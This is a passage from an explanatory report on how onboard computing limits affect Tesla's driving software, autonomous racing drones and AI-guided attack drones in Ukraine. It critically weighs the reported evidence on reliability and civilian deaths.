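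Tesla could separate the other causes in its own laboratory. Running the full network on pictures reduced to 1.2 megapixels would show roughly how much the cameras matter, though the network might need retraining for the smaller pictures. Running v14 Lite on the same small pictures would then show the effect of shrinking the network. Running v14 Lite on both computers would show whether the older one produces its output later or less regularly.

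Before June 2026, Hardware 3 cars were still using version 12.6 while newer cars had moved on to versions 13 and 14, so any difference found in comparisons from that period could also come from the age of the software. The older cars may have more worn cameras and cooling systems, and their owners may drive on different roads.

Crash statistics split by hardware could help, but Tesla doesn't appear to have published any. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of safety data for European regulators, divides fleet-wide crash rates by type of road, period and whether FSD or a person was driving. Tesla acknowledges that these rates don't account for weather, traffic or time of day. Its North American figures also cover the whole fleet, with one major collision per 5.1 to 5.7 million miles under FSD.

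Tesla probably has enough data for such a split. Customers drove nearly 2 billion miles with FSD in 2025, which at that rate means about 350 to 390 major collisions. If half of them involved Hardware 3, a difference in crash rates of more than about 20% would be unlikely to arise by chance. The 2025 data would mostly compare old software with new, so a fair test of v14 Lite needs data from after July 2026.

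Crash rates would also leave out many of the network's errors, because a driver supervises it. The car that approached the fallen tree did not crash, so its trip would count as safe. The number of times drivers had to intervene, split by hardware and road type, would be a more sensitive measure.

### Waymo's more expensive cars

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, accepted much higher hardware costs than Tesla. In 2023 Patel and Kostovic reported that Waymo and its then rival Cruise were using full-size graphics processors in their development cars, which cost ten times as much as Tesla's chips, and that both companies planned faster chips of their own. Waymo may use different computers now. Nebot and Berrio Perez estimate that the hardware in a Waymo car, which includes lidar and radar as well as cameras, costs about ten times as much as the hardware in a comparable Tesla.

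A car can carry such equipment more easily than a small drone can. An electric car uses roughly 15 kilowatts at 100 km/h, so a 100-watt computer adds less than 1%, and a 1,000-watt computer would add about 7%. In slow city traffic, where the car might average 4.5 kilowatts, the larger computer would add more than a fifth. The car could still drive, but its range would be noticeably shorter. Tesla therefore set its 100-watt limit partly by choice, so that the computer would fit older cars and be cheap enough to install in millions of new ones.

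Waymo's record can't show how much the extra computing power contributes to safety, because its cars also have more kinds of sensor and Waymo limits them to areas it has tested in advance. A Tesla owner can turn on FSD on almost any road, but has to supervise it.

The low price of Hardware 3 has also made it expensive to replace. An upgrade requires a new computer, cameras and wiring. Musk has said that service centres would do this work too slowly, so Tesla would need small factories in major cities. In July 2026 he told investors that it would make sense to upgrade the old cars at some point, perhaps with a computer that isn't in production yet. According to Electrek's *Tesla still has no real plan for Hardware 3 owners promised FSD* (2026), he gave no firm date or cost.

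## Drones that steer by onboard vision, in racing and in war

Tesla's driving network has to cope with almost any road. Drone racing is a much narrower task, and small networks running on a light onboard computer have beaten human champions at it. Finding the right object in a city is far harder than racing. According to Ukrainian investigators, in July 2026 a Russian attack drone with a computer from the same product family as the racing drones' computers chose its own target, crashed on the way and killed three civilians.

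### The 2025 race in Abu Dhabi

In April 2025, 14 teams competed in Abu Dhabi with drones that flew themselves. The organisers supplied the drones, which weighed just under a kilogram and had one camera, motion sensors and a Jetson Orin NX, a more powerful computer than the Orin Nano. In an indoor hall, the drones had to fly twice through 11 square gates, each with an opening of 1.5 metres. They received no position data from outside systems.

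The team from TU Delft, a Dutch university, won the time trial and then a knockout tournament against human pilots, who steered by live video from their drones. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports a top speed of 28 metres per second, or about 100 km/h. The Delft drone finished its first two races against humans in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, and neither opponent finished. Neither drone finished the final. The human pilots' crashes helped the Delft team, but its drone was also faster than the best human, who finished in 19.14 seconds.

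An earlier system, Swift, beat champions in 2022, winning 15 of 25 races. But Swift's developers controlled the hardware and the track, whereas in Abu Dhabi the organisers did (TU Delft, 2025).

### Why a small network was enough

The Delft team had a map of the gates and knew their exact shape, which turned a difficult vision problem into a fairly simple one. For each picture, the software works as follows:

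1. Predict where the next gates should appear, and keep only that part of the picture.
2. Mark the pixels that belong to a gate, using a neural network.
3. Find the gate's edges and calculate where they cross, which gives its corners.
4. Use the gate's known size and place on the map to calculate where the drone is.
5. Combine this position with the readings from the motion sensors.

A second neural network turns the estimated position, speed and tilt into motor commands 500 times a second. It has three layers of 64 units and roughly 10,000 weights, fewer than a single ACAS Xu network has. It runs on the drone's flight controller, a microcontroller, so the Jetson is free to process pictures.

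The team trained this control network in a simulator by trial and error. A simulator never matches a real drone exactly, so the software varied properties such as thrust, drag and motor response from flight to flight, typically by up to 40% or 50%. The network had to learn to fly all these different drones. On the fastest real lap, the measured forces sometimes differed from the standard model by more than 30%, but the drone still flew steadily.

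The map also helped when pictures were corrupted. Under hard acceleration, a camera cable sometimes touched other electronics, which corrupted between 8% and 75% of the pictures in ten recorded flights. One drone completed both laps with half its pictures corrupted. The network found no gates in the corrupted areas, and the software rejected any corners that didn't fit the expected view. In the flight with 75% corruption, the drone flew more than 25 metres without a valid picture, passed through one gate and crashed into the next. Another drone crashed when its camera failed completely.

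Delay was also manageable because the age of each picture was known. In simulations with pictures 17 milliseconds late, the typical position error was 29 centimetres when the software treated each picture as current and 10 centimetres when it corrected for the delay. That reduction is useful when the opening is only 1.5 metres wide.

A drone can win a race without being very reliable. Delft's most reliable controller succeeded in 88% of 43 flights, each lasting less than half a minute, and most of the failures came from development work or hardware problems. At that failure rate, a delivery service as busy as Amazon's would have about 700 failed flights a day. The version that won the time trial completed five of its seven flights. Both crashes happened because violent manoeuvres exceeded the range of the acceleration sensor. The team then changed the software to use calculated accelerations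 whenever the sensor readings became implausible, and the next three flights succeeded.

### Changes in light, course and traffic

A team from KAIST, a South Korean university, came third in the time trial. In *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025), Azhari, Han and colleagues report that their gate detector was unreliable at first in the competition hall. They had shortened the camera's exposure to reduce motion blur, which darkened the pictures, and the hall looked very different from their training tracks. They fixed the problem by adding pictures from the hall to the training data. The organisers removed a difficult part of the course after most teams struggled with it during practice.

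*On Your Own* (Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with sunlight through hangar windows. The team, from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, retrained part of its drone's vision system on pictures of the hangar. The autonomous drone crashed four times in 45 laps there, and the human champion MinChan Kim crashed twice in 63. Three of the autonomous drone's crashes were collisions with Kim's drone, and Kim kept flying after two of them.

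Other drones were a problem in Abu Dhabi too. Delft's software had no way to detect them, so Delft's drone flew into a slower one in a race between four AI drones. In a second group of four, no drone finished.

The results were similar in January 2026. TII had the fastest AI drone, with a lap of 12.032 seconds against 12.832 for Delft, according to Bernama, the Malaysian news agency. But Kim beat TII's drone five heats to four when the drone hit a gate in the last heat. *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026) quotes Aaesha Al Shehhi of TII, who said that unfamiliar lighting can affect the camera and that air disturbed by a nearby drone can affect the sensors. She also said the drone can't recover from a crash as Kim can. Only one of four drones finished that year's group race.

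Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, had warned of the same weaknesses in Swift. It could fail if the track looked different from its training pictures, and they hadn't trained it to recover after a crash. Of its ten losses, four came from hitting a gate, four from colliding with the opponent and two from flying too slowly.

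A larger computer alone would not have fixed most of these failures, because the drones lacked training in the right light or any training with other drones nearby. It might help a little with avoiding other drones, since Bahnam and colleagues say the main challenge in adding collision avoidance is to do it without too much extra computation.

### Small and large object detectors

A racing drone has to recognise one kind of object, while a drone over a city may have to distinguish people, trucks, fuel tanks and thousands of other things, partly hidden and seen from any angle. The size of the network matters much more for that harder task.

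In August 2023, Miller and Lohn compared the tiny and largest versions of YOLOv7, a family of networks that find objects in a picture and draw a box around each one. The largest version had 25 times as many weights as the tiny one and needed 60 times as many calculations. The table shows both versions' scores on a standard collection of pictures and the KAIST team's 2025 results for racing gates. The measure, mean average precision, combines how many objects a detector finds, how often it is right and how well the boxes fit, so a score of 57% doesn't mean that 43% of its detections are wrong.

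| Detector | Task | Precision | Time per picture on the Jetson Orin NX |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv7, largest | Many kinds of object | about 57% | – |
| YOLOv7, tiny | Many kinds of object | 38.7% | – |
| YOLOv8, medium | Racing gates | 88.5% | 25 ms |
| YOLOv8, small | Racing gates | 87.7% | 16 ms |
| YOLOv8, nano | Racing gates | 86.5% | 13 ms |

The tiny YOLOv7 scores 18 points below the largest YOLOv7, but on gates the nano YOLOv8 scores only 2 points below the medium one. The medium version used 25 of the 33 milliseconds that the limited computer had for each picture, so the KAIST team chose the small version, which scores less than a point lower. The comparisons use different model families, and the medium YOLOv8 is not the largest, so the choice of models may explain part of the contrast. Still, a network plausibly needs fewer weights to recognise a single, fixed shape.

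The YOLOv7 scores are more than three years old, and the gap may have changed as detectors of all sizes improved. The hardware has become less of an obstacle. The computer on a one-kilogram racing drone can run the medium YOLOv8 about 40 times a second, although Miller and Lohn expected small drones to need the smallest detectors.

Even large detectors were unreliable in 2023. The best scored about 65%, and Miller and Lohn cite a test on more realistic pictures in which performance fell by 40–45%. They concluded that open-source detectors were not accurate or robust enough for automatic targeting, even after further training for the task.

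When a drone searches for something rare, false detections can outnumber real ones even if the error rate is low. Suppose a rescue drone is looking for one lost hiker and its detector examines 10,000 rocks, bushes and tree stumps. If it mistakes one in a thousand for a person, it reports ten false hikers along with the real one. A rescuer can check all eleven pictures in a minute. If a weapon acts on its detections without such a check, each false detection can kill somebody.

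### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. Kramer (2026) investigated the strike for The New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators found that Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where its software was to choose the exact target, most likely propane tanks.

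The drone did not reach the tanks. It failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

Investigators gave several reasons for believing no human was steering it. The drones they examined from this and other attacks had cameras but no antennas, and the group of about six that flew that day sent no radio signals. The wreckage contained Jetson Orin computers. Officials said they could read the stored pictures of the terrain and the code that listed target types because the data was not encrypted.

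The code is the most important evidence because, as DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) explains, a drone without an antenna could be flying to fixed coordinates, and finding a computer on board doesn't show what it was used for. Nvidia confirmed that the photographed computers were Jetson Orins, but the account of the code comes from Ukrainian officials, whose country is at war with Russia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the wreckage shown to reporters came from two drones other than the one that killed the three civilians. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, told Kramer the attack would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

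None of these reports gives a reason why the drone hit the wall or attributes the crash to a lack of computing power. The software may have misjudged the drone's position or failed to detect the building, or the drone may have had a mechanical fault. A larger computer would have helped in only some of these cases. The crash also happened on the way to the target, so it reveals little about how well the software recognised propane tanks.

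### Evidence on reliability in Ukraine

Neither army appears to have published how often its self-targeting drones choose the right target. DroneXL cites Zaporizhzhia's acting mayor, who counted 54 Russian drone strikes on the city's petrol stations in 24 days, which killed four people. But the count doesn't separate AI-guided drones from others, so nobody can calculate an error rate from it.

Comments by officers and experts suggest that the Russian system is still experimental. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, said the Russians are looking for its mistakes in order to correct them. Some of the AI-guided drones failed to explode, although that may have nothing to do with the AI. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute described the drone as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". If so, its makers face the same gap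 between simulation and reality as the racing teams, though the teams could practise in the hall and add pictures from it to their training data.

An entry in the OECD's incident database, *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), reports that another Russian drone attacked groups of people, including at markets. The summary is AI-generated and doesn't show whether the software mistook civilians for soldiers or the drone's operators meant it to attack crowds.

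Evidence about Ukraine's own drones is equally thin. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) describes a single test about two years earlier, in which ten autonomous drones flew to the front near Bakhmut and reportedly killed two Russian soldiers. According to *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), there was apparently no video of what the drones attacked. Pilots later sent other drones, found the bodies and concluded that the autonomous drones had killed the men. The pilots couldn't tell from this how many targets the drones had missed or what else they had hit.

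Reports also differ on what Ukraine allows. Company representatives said the government bans AI in the final stage of an attack, but Kramer writes that both armies already use it in that stage, after a human pilot has chosen the target. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, said the country had tested fully autonomous drones in Crimea.

Kramer reports that some experts consider weapons with AI safer than ordinary shells and unguided bombs, because they can examine a target before striking. Rights groups and the Red Cross object to leaving the decision to strike to software, which may fail to tell civilians from soldiers. The intended target of the Zaporizhzhia attack was a petrol station in a city, so better recognition would not have made the attack safe for civilians.
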